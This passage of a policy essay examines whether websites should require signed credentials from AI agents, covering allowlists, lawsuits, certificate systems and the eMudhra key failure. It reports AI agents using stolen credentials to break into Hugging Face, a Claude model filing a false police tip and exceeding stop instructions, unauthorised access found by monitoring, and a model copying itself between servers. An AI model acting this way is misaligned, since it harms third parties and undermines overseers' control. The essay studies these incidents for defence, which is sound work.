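Hugging Face therefore saw a confusing mix of visitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which came from many short-lived computing environments and ran through ordinary web services. The agents used a stolen credential to add 181 devices to Hugging Face's internal network, according to Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*.

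Refusing unsigned agents might have blocked some of the early steps. If Hugging Face had required every program to sign its requests with a key from an allowlist, as well as send a user's token, the exposed tokens would not have been enough. The agents under test probably had no access to the key that signs ChatGPT agent's requests. But Hugging Face's users routinely access the site through scripts they write themselves, using tokens to show that the scripts have permission. The rule would have blocked most of those scripts until the people who wrote them got onto the allowlist.

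It would have done little about the later steps, because once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, much of the activity came from inside the company and used its credentials. A similar rule at Modal would have helped only if the customer had switched it on, and this customer had not even set a password on the application.

### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) rates the real-world impact as minimal.

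In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On July 18, the model filled in the site's tip form, writing that the sender remembered someone near a certain street who matched the description. The page had described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

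The disclosure also reports that Haiku 4.5 submitted another form several times, apparently expecting one more confirmation page, although Anthropic had told it to stop before the last step. In another case, a state agency's website gave every visitor an access token, and Claude Mythos 5 used it to reach public records that the agency charges for. The agency's server received a valid token each time, although the agency had not meant the token to give access to the paid records.

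Anthropic both developed and operated these agents. A signature naming Anthropic would have been accurate every time, but it would not have changed what the agents did.

A signature on the tip could have told the police whom to call. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip before Anthropic notified them, because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter had no information about the sender.

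### Which attackers an identity requirement stops

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much identity checks help against different attackers. They simulated a group of eight organisations whose agents handle student records, and staged 14 kinds of attack on two of them. They ran most attacks 75 times, testing five wordings on each of five language models and repeating each test three times. A panel of models judged whether each attack had failed.

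Nguyen and Husain then added four layers of checks, one at a time:

1. The sender has to sign each request with a private key.
2. A member organisation has to have issued a certificate for that key, and nobody may have cancelled it.
3. The agent's model, tools and standing instructions have to match an approved version.
4. Each time an agent reads or changes a record, the action has to obey a short set of rules.

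The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed, for eight of the 14 attacks.

| Attacker | No checks | Signature only | All four layers | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key | 20 | 100 | 100 | Signature |
| Impostor with a certificate from outside the group | 53 | 56 | 100 | Certificate check |
| Partner organisation under an attacker's control | 37 | 37 | 100 | Cancelling the partner's access |
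| Someone who secretly swaps an agent's model | 0 | 0 | 100 | Model check |
| Someone who resubmits an old transaction | 15 | 13 | 75 | Rules for each action |
| Partner's agent that orders a change to another organisation's records | 15 | 19 | 71 | Rules for each action |
| Author of hidden instructions in a document | 51 | 53 | 52 | Nothing |
| Agents that combine private data from two offices | 31 | 21 | 32 | Nothing |

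Across all 14 attacks, requiring a signature raised the average from 43% to 49%, and using all four layers raised it to 84%. The signature made a clear difference only against the outsider, and only because he had no key. If he had generated one, he would have passed the signature check and failed the certificate check. Similarly, an ownerless model can sign its requests but still has to get onto an allowlist.

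The impostor had no working certificate, although Nguyen and Husain call this case a "stolen certificate". A thief who took a member's private key would pass the first two layers, and they acknowledge that their system can't detect this. The model check also relies on the computer running the agent to report accurately what it is running.

The result for hidden instructions depended heavily on the model. Two of the five never resisted them, while another resisted in 93% of trials. All five were older models, and most were small, so current models may do better. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise when no check could have caused them, and this includes the changes in the last row.

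The checks barely affected normal work. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without them and 92% with them. But all of those agents belonged to member organisations, so the simulation doesn't show how much the checks would hinder a legitimate outsider such as the hobbyist.

### Making credentials harder to steal and easier to cancel

A security chip can create a private key and never release it. Software sends the chip a message and gets back a signature, so a thief who copies every file on the computer still doesn't have the key. Many laptops and phones already contain such a chip, and people use it when they log in with a *passkey* instead of a password.

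Passkeys need a person to approve each login, so an agent working alone can't use them. Ganesan proposes a version for agents in which a chip holds a different key for each service. A person signs a statement of what the agent may do and for how long, and approves risky actions on her phone. The software that launched the agent, rather than the model, identifies the connected site to the chip. Injected text might make the model mistake a fake site for the real one, but the chip would have no key for the fake site. Each signature also includes a number that must increase each time. If it doesn't, the service treats the key as copied and cancels it.

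If Hugging Face had tied its users' tokens to keys in their own hardware, the tokens that OpenAI's agents found would have been useless by themselves. But Ganesan has not yet fully implemented this design, and it has limits. Malicious software on the same computer can request a signature from the chip. The design blocks requests from programs it did not launch, but on some systems it can't reliably identify those programs. Injected text can still make the agent misuse a service that its user has allowed. Hardware keys also don't stop someone who rents an account, because he has the platform's permission to use its signature.

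A credential can also expire quickly. Suppose it lasts for a time L, a thief steals it at a random moment during that time, and its owner needs a time D to notice and cancel it. On average, the thief can use it for

D − D²/(2L) if D ≤ L, or L/2 if D > L.

If D is three days, a credential that lasts 90 days gives the thief about 2.95 days, while one that lasts an hour gives 30 minutes. Expiry therefore matters most when owners are slow to notice. A token that lasted an hour would probably also have expired before any agent found it in a public dataset. But a thief who keeps control of the owner's computer can collect each new credential as it arrives, and an agent can do a lot before a longer-lived credential expires. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents went from running commands on one part of a server to gaining administrative control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

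Cancelling a credential before it expires is called *revocation*. It works only once the cancellation has reached every service that accepts the credential. A shop working from a saved copy of a key directory will find out late, as it would with a registry. Ganesan's design would automatically send cancellations to the parties that need them. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, each organisation keeps its own list of cancelled credentials, and they did not measure how long a cancellation would take to spread.

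Revocation is also a weak threat against a platform whose users share one signature, because the shop would lose all of them as customers. The hobbyist's signature covers only her, so the shop would lose just one customer by cutting her off.

Monitoring by the platform that runs an agent becomes more important when harmful activity arrives with valid credentials. The platform can see the user's instructions and what the agent does on other sites, while a shop sees only the agent's visits to its own site. A developer can also stop an action before it reaches any website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

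Monitoring still misses incidents, even when a company is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, a set of transcripts that the search had missed revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. The much milder police tip came to light only after Anthropic had published those results.

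### Whether there is someone to call

Those who favour allowlists can reasonably reply that even when a harmful agent has a valid credential, the credential can be traced to somebody who can be told to stop. That is more than the shop can expect with an ownerless model.

The reply works well when a developer's own agent misbehaves. On July 20, within about a day of the alert that started its investigation, OpenAI stopped the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion. By July 25 it had halted all use of the research model mainly responsible. Anthropic shut down the automated test that had produced the police tip and added a check to future tests.

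The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered four days later that the agents were its own, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored in someone else's account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own records showed the same account. If OpenAI had signed the agents' requests, Hugging Face could have contacted the company on the first day. Instead, the credentials it saw led to users who had only exposed a token.

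A valid credential leads the shop to someone who can end the problem only when the credential belongs to whoever is causing it. If a credential is stolen, the person it names is usually a victim, who can cancel it but can't stop the thief. If an account is rented, the platform can close it and give the payment records to the police, but the renter may open another under a different name. In a prompt injection, the user can switch off her agent, but the author of the hidden text can wait for the next agent. Cancelling the credential still helps the shop in all of these cases, because it forces the attacker to find a new one.

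### When a credential replaces other checks

An accepted credential can also lead a service to check less carefully. If the Philadelphia police site had let tips from well-known companies bypass its spam filter, a signed version of Claude's tip would have gone to investigators. Maynard's warning about exempting familiar-looking agents from checks applies to signed agents too.

Suppose M harmful agents visit a shop, and a share s of them carry a credential it accepts. The shop's ordinary checks, such as those for fraud at checkout, catch a share c of harmful agents. If the shop admits all agents and checks every one, (1 − c)M harmful agents succeed. If it refuses unattested agents and exempts the rest from checks, sM succeed. The second policy therefore lets more harmful agents succeed whenever s > 1 − c.

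The table uses invented numbers, with 200 harmful agents and checks that catch 90% of them. It also assumes that the shop can recognise every unattested agent, which favours the two policies that refuse them.

| Policy | Harmful agents that succeed if 5% have credentials | If 50% have credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Admit all agents and check them | 20 | 20 |
| Refuse unattested agents, exempt the rest from checks | 10 | 100 |
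| Refuse unattested agents and check the rest | 1 | 10 |

If more services refuse unattested agents, attackers will have more reason to steal or rent an accepted identity, so the share of harmful agents with valid credentials is likely to grow. A shop that drops its checks could go from 10 harmful agents to 100.

A shop that keeps its checks stops more harmful agents if it also refuses unattested ones, but the checks provide most of the protection. They cut the number of harmful agents that succeed from 200 to 20 without turning anyone away for lack of a credential. Refusing unattested agents stops another 19 if few attackers have credentials, or another 10 if half do, but it also shuts out every legitimate agent that can't get onto the shop's list.

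## Who loses when unsigned agents are refused

Refusing unsigned agents harms some of their owners far more than others. Meta can sign all of Muse's requests, and it can turn to its lawyers and retail partners if a website still refuses them. People who run their own software have fewer options.

### People without a signature that shops accept

The largest group is probably people who run open-weight models on their own machines, for example to save money or keep their documents private. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its open-weight Llama models more than a billion times. That count includes repeat downloads, and most copies have probably never browsed a website, so it reflects the models' popularity but not how many are used as agents.

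Open-weight models are capable enough to shop for cameras. In Air and colleagues' tests, one copied itself from server to server, which is much harder than filling a shopping basket. The same skills make these models useful to criminals, so a shop has some reason to be wary of them.

Archives and researchers also send automated visitors, and Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, point out that they have done so peacefully for decades under the voluntary rules of robots.txt. A large archive can probably get onto an allowlist because it has a well-known name and steady traffic, but a doctoral student whose program runs for two weeks has little time to build a record. Some research also only works if the website doesn't recognise the researcher. If someone testing whether a shop charges customers different prices identified her agent, the shop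 could show it a better price.

People with disabilities may lose the most from a single refusal. Engadget notes that a user whose agent is blocked may have to go back to using the keyboard. Most people would find that annoying, but a customer with little use of her hands may rely on an agent because typing is hard for her. Bot checks were a problem for disabled people long before agents existed. In 2005, the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, warned that CAPTCHAs shut out people who can't see the puzzles.

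Small developers also matter to blind people. Michael Curran, a blind programmer in Australia, began writing the free screen reader NVDA in 2006, and it became one of the most widely used in the world. He didn't need websites' permission, because a screen reader works on a page that the browser has already loaded. Someone who wrote an agent for blind shoppers today might need permission from every shop.

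Probably few people have lost a purchase this way so far. The Israeli news report *המרד נגד ה-AI* (ynet) cites a survey by the payments company NMI in which only 3% of US adults trusted AI agents to complete purchases. But the rules that services adopt now will also affect agents that people don't use yet.

### Why admission favours large companies

Getting an agent admitted takes about the same work whether it has one user or ten million. Suppose each admission costs c in staff time, an agent needs n admissions to be useful, and it has u users. The cost per user is then

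nc / u.

If getting an agent accepted costs $100 per site, access to 200 sites costs $20,000. That is a fifth of a cent per user for a company with 10 million users, and $4 per user for a start-up with 5,000. A hobbyist who is her agent's only user would have to pay the whole $20,000 to compare camera prices at 200 shops.

A central list can reduce the number of approvals a developer needs to one, which helps her a lot if the list's keeper accepts her. But if the keeper requires a minimum amount of traffic, as Cloudflare reportedly has, a new agent needs users to produce that traffic and access to websites to attract those users. Agent Community warns that new and niche agents "start on the back foot" for this reason.

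Large companies can also negotiate. After Amazon blocked Muse, Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let the assistant shop on their sites, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Those retailers had a reason to negotiate because Meta could send them many customers. A shop has less reason to negotiate with a hobbyist, who can offer it only one.

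The company that runs the checks may also sell products to the people it checks. Cloudflare filters traffic for websites and rents out browsers for agents. Its *Building an open Agentic Internet* also promotes a service that converts web pages into a form agents can read more cheaply, along with standards that let agents pay merchants. Hogg and Hwang ask whether a new crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners would end up on its block list. They give no example, but an applicant can't easily rule it out because Cloudflare decides who gets listed.

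A service may compete with the agents it refuses. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, has answered some queries in Amazon's search bar by default since May 2026 (Bloomberg, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Amazon also offers Buy for Me, which buys products from other retailers' websites for customers. If Amazon shuts out every other agent, customers who want help from AI on its site have to use Amazon's.

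### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity has tested how far US law helps a service keep an agent out. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent called the Assistant. An Amazon customer can have the Assistant log in to her account, compare cameras and order one.

Amazon asked Perplexity in 2024 to stop using agents on its store. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It alleged that requests from Comet's assistant looked like ordinary browsing, that Perplexity had ignored several demands to stop, and that private account information was going to Perplexity's servers, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?*.

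In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. Stays during the appeal prevented the order from taking effect.

Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Several outside groups supported Perplexity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, which publishes open-weight models, joined the digital rights group EFF in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

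On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the Assistant sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next, and the browser on the customer's own computer then contacts Amazon. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers gave the instructions.

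The judges disagreed. They reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the customer is the person using it. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent. They wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

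The ruling covers only Perplexity's access under the two anti-hacking laws, on the facts the court had. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as leaving other claims open, including tort claims (civil wrongs). According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court didn't order Amazon to serve any agent, so Amazon could still block Comet by technical means.

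The hobbyist gains less from the ruling than Perplexity does, because if she sends her own agent to Amazon, she is the one accessing its computers. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users instead. He sees a conflict between two reasonable concerns: people shouldn't face legal trouble for failing to check every website's terms, but Amazon had stated very clearly that it didn't want these agents.

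Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of judges, but the court refused on September 10, without any judge requesting a vote. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. On December 1, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

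Amazon's security concern has some basis. *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026) describes a separate suit that a group of Comet users filed in late November. They allege that Comet collected their browsing histories and sent them to Perplexity even after they had opted out. No court has ruled on the claim, but unlike Amazon, the users have no shopping business to protect.

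### Security and commercial motives

One test of a service's motives for refusing an agent is whether it would admit the agent if the developer fixed the security problem. The answer is fairly clear in Amazon's case against Muse.

Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself, that it appeared to store passwords, and that Meta had not told Amazon it would visit. Meta had said on the day Muse launched that each user gets a separate virtual computer in the cloud, where a program holds the passwords. According to Meta, the model receives only stand-ins, which another program replaces with the real passwords as a request leaves the virtual computer. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's description and no published evidence for Amazon's suspicion about password storage, so an outsider can't tell how serious the risk is.

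But fixing all three problems might not get Muse admitted. Amazon's robots.txt also disallows GoogleAgent-Shopping across the entire site, although that agent has a published name. In November 2025, Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for ChatGPT and also gives its name, according to Modern Retail (2025). Amazon has publicly asked agents to respect a service's decision about whether to take part, and an agent can't meet that request by becoming more secure.

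Amazon applies a similar rule to its own agent, Buy for Me, which identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But a small brand may not know it can opt out, or may need the sales, so the right to refuse agents is worth more to Amazon than to most of the shops Buy for Me visits.

Amazon earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages. An agent can skip the sponsored products and pick the cheapest camera. Constantin reports Amazon's complaint that agents also bypass its personalised recommendations. Platforms are losing the power to decide what a customer sees and in what order, which Anita Srinivasan, in Tech Policy Press, calls "experiential control", and this power has little to do with whether the agent is safe.

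Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents whose companies pay for its data licensing programme. The rule looks purely commercial, since paying for a licence doesn't make an agent safer. It may still be reasonable, because the reviews are Yelp's product. Even if the hobbyist's agent had a signature, Yelp would refuse it unless she also bought a licence.

Reports conflict on whether Delta Air Lines blocks AI agents. The Verge, as excerpted by Slashdot, reports that Delta prevents agents from booking tickets. Engadget reports that Delta has no integration for outside agents and didn't confirm whether it deliberately blocks any. An airline can lack an integration without intending to keep agents out.

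ynet reports that Tapestry, which owns the fashion brand Coach, lets agents browse its sites but not buy, mainly because it fears fraudulent orders. The restriction fits a security motive because it covers only the step at which fraud happens.

| Refusal | Security reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon blocks Comet | Account data reaches Perplexity's servers | Advertising and Amazon's own assistants |
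| Amazon blocks Muse | Muse may store customers' passwords | Advertising and Amazon's own assistants |
| Yelp admits only paying agents | None reported | Sale of data licences |
| Delta has no booking access for agents | None reported | None reported |
| Tapestry blocks purchases only | Fraudulent orders | None reported |

The banks that restricted agents in October 2026 also had both security and commercial motives. The security reason can still be valid, but a service that gains from restricting agents has less reason to look for a milder safeguard, such as asking the customer to confirm each order.

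Meta responded to the refusals by arguing that a business that rejects a personal agent rejects the customer behind it, according to VirasoroVirtual. Amazon can risk refusing agents because many customers will do the shopping themselves rather than go elsewhere. A small camera shop that annoys its customers is more likely to lose them.

### The gatekeeper argument

Critics of allowlists worry most about one company keeping the list for a large part of the web. Hogg and Hwang object that Cloudflare can change its block list at any time without public oversight. They argue that its decisions effectively become policy for millions of sites because site owners rarely change default settings. They wrote in July 2025 about crawlers that collect training data, but the same concern applies to agents now that Cloudflare has a default setting for those too.

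They put Cloudflare's share of the market for bot protection and similar software at over 82%, but then write that more than 82% of the web uses it to detect bots. The second claim contradicts their own estimate that only about 20% of websites use Cloudflare at all. Control over a fifth of the web is still a lot of power for one company.

In an essay quoted in Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, Jordi Montes objects more broadly to builders having to ask one company for approval, though he accepts that some agents are malicious and that websites need ways to identify them. He summarises his alternative as "protocols, not gatekeepers". An agent would carry proof that a particular person had authorised it, and any website could check this proof without consulting Cloudflare.

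Ingram adds the example of Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, to show how much depends on one company's judgment. Cloudflare cut the forum off, which left it exposed to attacks. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the decision "a dangerous one that we are not comfortable with", but made it anyway. Few people would miss Kiwi Farms, but a hobbyist might still wonder what would happen if Cloudflare made a mistake about her.

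Agent Community gives a more commercial explanation. Careful vetting makes the "Verified" label trustworthy, and Cloudflare can sell that trust to large customers. The label works best for websites that use Cloudflare's own tools, which gives them a reason to stay with Cloudflare. This is ordinary business behaviour, but it gives Cloudflare little incentive to make a rival's list equally useful.

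Several critics would profit from a more open web. Montes runs a service that lets agents make and accept payments, as Ingram discloses. The clearest case is Bright Data, which sells tools for collecting web data. Its chief executive, Or Lenchner, argues in the company's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* that blanket blocks don't stop data collection but make it more expensive and shut out small businesses. He then advertises a Bright Data product that lets agents search the web "without getting blocked". His company may gain from blocks, because they give people a reason to buy a way around them. He could still be right that small businesses suffer most, since a large company can more easily pay for such a product.

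Defenders of allowlists can fairly reply that website owners choose these tools and can switch them off. Cloudflare presents signing as a way for publishers to "decide who they welcome and who they don't". If a photographer doesn't want agents on her site, it isn't obvious why a hobbyist's wish to send one should outweigh hers. The argument is weakest for default settings, because an owner who never opened them hasn't really chosen them.

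Hogg and Hwang concede that crawlers ignoring robots.txt have raised small publishers' bandwidth bills and threatened their sites' stability. An open policy therefore also hurts some people, including hobbyists who run websites rather than agents. Rate limits would solve part of this problem, but they work less well against a crawler that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses.

The third reply is that the signing protocol is open. Agent Community agrees and calls signatures the right building block. It objects to Cloudflare's list, which websites could replace or supplement without abandoning signatures.

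Hogg and Hwang would rather extend robots.txt so that website owners can state more detailed preferences about AI. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) develops a similar idea for agents, with each website publishing an `agent-permissions.json` file that states what they may do there. A hobbyist's agent could read and obey the file without being on anyone's list. The proposal assumes that many agents would comply if they had the chance, which would let websites concentrate on blocking the rest. An ownerless model could ignore the file, but it can also get past an allowlist by posing as a customer.

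Srinivasan supports verifiable identity but warns that a "cartel" could emerge if only a few providers can vouch for agents. She wants simple registration and exemptions for the smallest operators, and thinks competition authorities should watch how platforms use these tools. Exempt agents would need low limits on what they can do, because otherwise an attacker could split his traffic among a thousand agents that each look small.

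### Web Environment Integrity

People have already argued about whether websites should refuse software that nobody vouches for. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would let a website ask for a signed statement about a visitor's device and software. An attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, would examine the device and sign the statement. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, advertising fraud and cheating in games.

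The proposal met fierce opposition when it became widely known in July 2023. Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers objected that websites could use it to turn away people with an unfamiliar browser or operating system. Google's engineers had considered a safeguard called a *holdback*, in which browsers would randomly withhold the statement on a small share of visits. Websites would then be deterred from refusing everyone without a statement, because they would lose some of their ordinary visitors.

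Google dropped the proposal that November. It planned to test a much narrower version for media embedded in Android apps.

This outcome shows that public opposition can stop a large company, but agent allowlists are harder to stop this way. Google's proposal affected ordinary browser users, and rival browser makers had an obvious reason to fight it. Fewer people use agents, so there are fewer to complain. Cloudflare can also change its own product's default settings without other companies' agreement.

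A shop could still use the holdback idea by admitting a random 5% of unsigned agents to its product pages and watching what they do, to learn how many are harmful. A bank couldn't sensibly do this with transfers, because one bad transfer costs too much.

### What happened to small email servers

Email is a closer precedent because its protocols are open and its signatures are freely available. Anyone can set up a mail server and send a message to a Gmail address. Since 2007, the DKIM standard has let the server sign each message with a key tied to its domain. Like a Web Bot Auth signature, a DKIM signature shows which domain takes responsibility for the message but not whether the message is spam.

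Signing email didn't guarantee that large providers would treat small senders fairly. These providers also judge a sender by its past mail and the reputation of its network address. A small server sends too little mail to build much of a record, and its address may once have belonged to a spammer or be next to a spammer's. The engineer Carlos Fenollosa gave up running his own mail server in September 2022, after 23 years. He had followed the recommended practices, but large providers still rejected his messages or put them where recipients didn't see them.

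The large providers had good reasons to be strict, since spam would otherwise make email almost unusable. They have also been more lenient with small senders in one respect. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends mail to Gmail users to authenticate it by at least one of two methods, but those who send more than about 5,000 messages a day have to use both and meet several further requirements. A minimum traffic requirement for agents would instead make admission harder for small operators, who can do the least damage.

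Most people and small firms now send email through a large provider, so they can still reach everyone but depend on that provider's rules and prices. The hobbyist could similarly rent a browser from Amazon or Browserbase. A shop that trusts the platform's signature would then admit her agent, even if it had refused her own signature. She would pay rent, and her browsing would pass through the platform's computers. The shop would also know less about her than when she signed for herself.

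## Free credentials for every developer, on the model of web certificates

If shops accepted a credential that anyone could get for free, the hobbyist could keep running her own agent and still use it on their sites. Websites have had a credential like this since 2015. When a browser opens a site over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, it checks the site's *certificate*, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain. Organisations called *certificate authorities* issue certificates, and a browser accepts them from any authority on its list.

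### Free certificates came before the warnings

Certificates used to be difficult to set up and could cost hundreds of dollars a year, according to the *Internet Health Report*. Then a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), started a certificate authority called Let's Encrypt that gave them away. It issued its first certificate in September 2015, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025), and ten years later it was issuing ten million on some days.

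Browsers penalised unencrypted sites only afterwards, and slowly. In January 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords, Threatpost reported at the time. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, unless the user has already agreed and visits regularly. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

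The warnings are rare because encryption has spread so far. HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of the pages people opened in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020, with little change since (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025). Firefox's share is lower, but it rose from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80% in late 2025 (Willison, 2025). Part of the remainder is probably company intranets and home routers, which can't easily get certificates. When Thompson and colleagues excluded these, Chrome's share on Linux rose from 84% to nearly 97%. On Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, HTTPS carried almost 99% of people's requests but only about 88% of bots' (TechnologyChecker, *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026*, 2026).

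Along with Let's Encrypt, browser warnings about sites without certificates pushed owners to get them, and hosting companies such as Squarespace and Shopify built free certificates into their customers' sites. If browsers had introduced the warnings while a certificate still cost hundreds of dollars, small sites would have had to pay or lose visitors.

For agents, these steps are happening in the opposite order. Cloudflare already blocks unverified bots by default, although no free credential exists that most services accept.

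### Getting a certificate without a human

A small program on the website's server does all the work. Let’s Encrypt's *How It Works* describes the steps:

1. The program generates a key pair for its account and names the domain it wants a certificate for.
2. Let's Encrypt sets a challenge, such as placing a certain file at a certain address on that site.
3. The program places the file, and Let's Encrypt fetches it from several points on the internet. This check can't use HTTPS, so an attacker might be able to fake the answer on one route, but faking it on all of them is much harder.
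4. The program sends a signed request containing the site's public key. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate and enters it in public logs.
5. Before the certificate expires, the program repeats the process.

Certificates from Let's Encrypt normally last 90 days. From February 10, 2027, new ones will last 64 days, and in 2028 the default will fall to 45, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026). Owners who want less exposure to a stolen key can already choose six-day certificates. A program can renew these at no extra cost, so owners don't have to do it by hand every few days.

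Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the owner is or what the site is for.

### How browsers police the issuers

An authority that issued certificates to the wrong people could undermine the whole system, so browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a *root programme* that sets rules for authorities, and they build the *root* certificates of those they accept into their software. The root signs *intermediate* certificates, which sign the certificates of individual sites. In 2021 Firefox recognised about 150 roots and nearly 3,000 intermediates, according to Mozilla's *Improving the Quality of Publicly Trusted Intermediate CA Certificates with Enhanced Oversight* (2021). Mozilla holds the operator of a root responsible for every certificate beneath it.

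The public logs let outsiders check the authorities' work. For example, a bank can search them for certificates in its name that it never requested. Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* explains that browsers reject a certificate without proof of logging, so a secretly issued one is of little use against browsers.

Browser makers do remove certificate authorities. In 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock because they had repeatedly broken rules and had not kept promises to improve. Entrust had been removed the year before, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025). Those removals followed months or years of complaints, but in October 2026 eMudhra was removed within days.

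On April 30, 2025, staff at eMudhra, an Indian company, moved new intermediate keys between two makes of security hardware. They used their own script, and one line of it kept only the first byte of some keys, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. A private key of this kind should be a random number more than 100 digits long. Eight of eMudhra's were smaller than 256, and one was 4. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates in under a second, then forged a certificate for any website.

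The keys went unnoticed for almost 18 months and through two rounds of audits. Nobody at eMudhra had tested them, and the industry's rules didn't require such tests. An outsider may have spotted an early sign in June 2025, when they reported that signatures on some of eMudhra's lists of cancelled certificates were failing. eMudhra replied, in an incident report published by Mozilla (2025), that it had signed six of the lists with the wrong key configuration.

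On October 17, 2026, a researcher known as Wayne recovered all eight keys. He used each one to sign the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" and sent the results to eMudhra and the browser makers. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight intermediates that day. eMudhra cancelled them within 14 hours, according to *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (The Free Press Journal). Apple and Microsoft had blocked them by October 20. *How a flaw in eMudhra's digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Google found no website certificates from the affected intermediates in the public logs.

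Mozilla then removed the root certificate above the weak keys, and eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates would need replacing. The company's board decided on October 22 to leave the business. In November, Microsoft moved to drop eMudhra's ten remaining roots.

The browser makers could act this fast because a few companies control which certificates most browsers trust. Other software was slower. On Macs, command-line tools such as curl, which some agents use to fetch pages, kept trusting the bad certificates until Apple updated the operating system.

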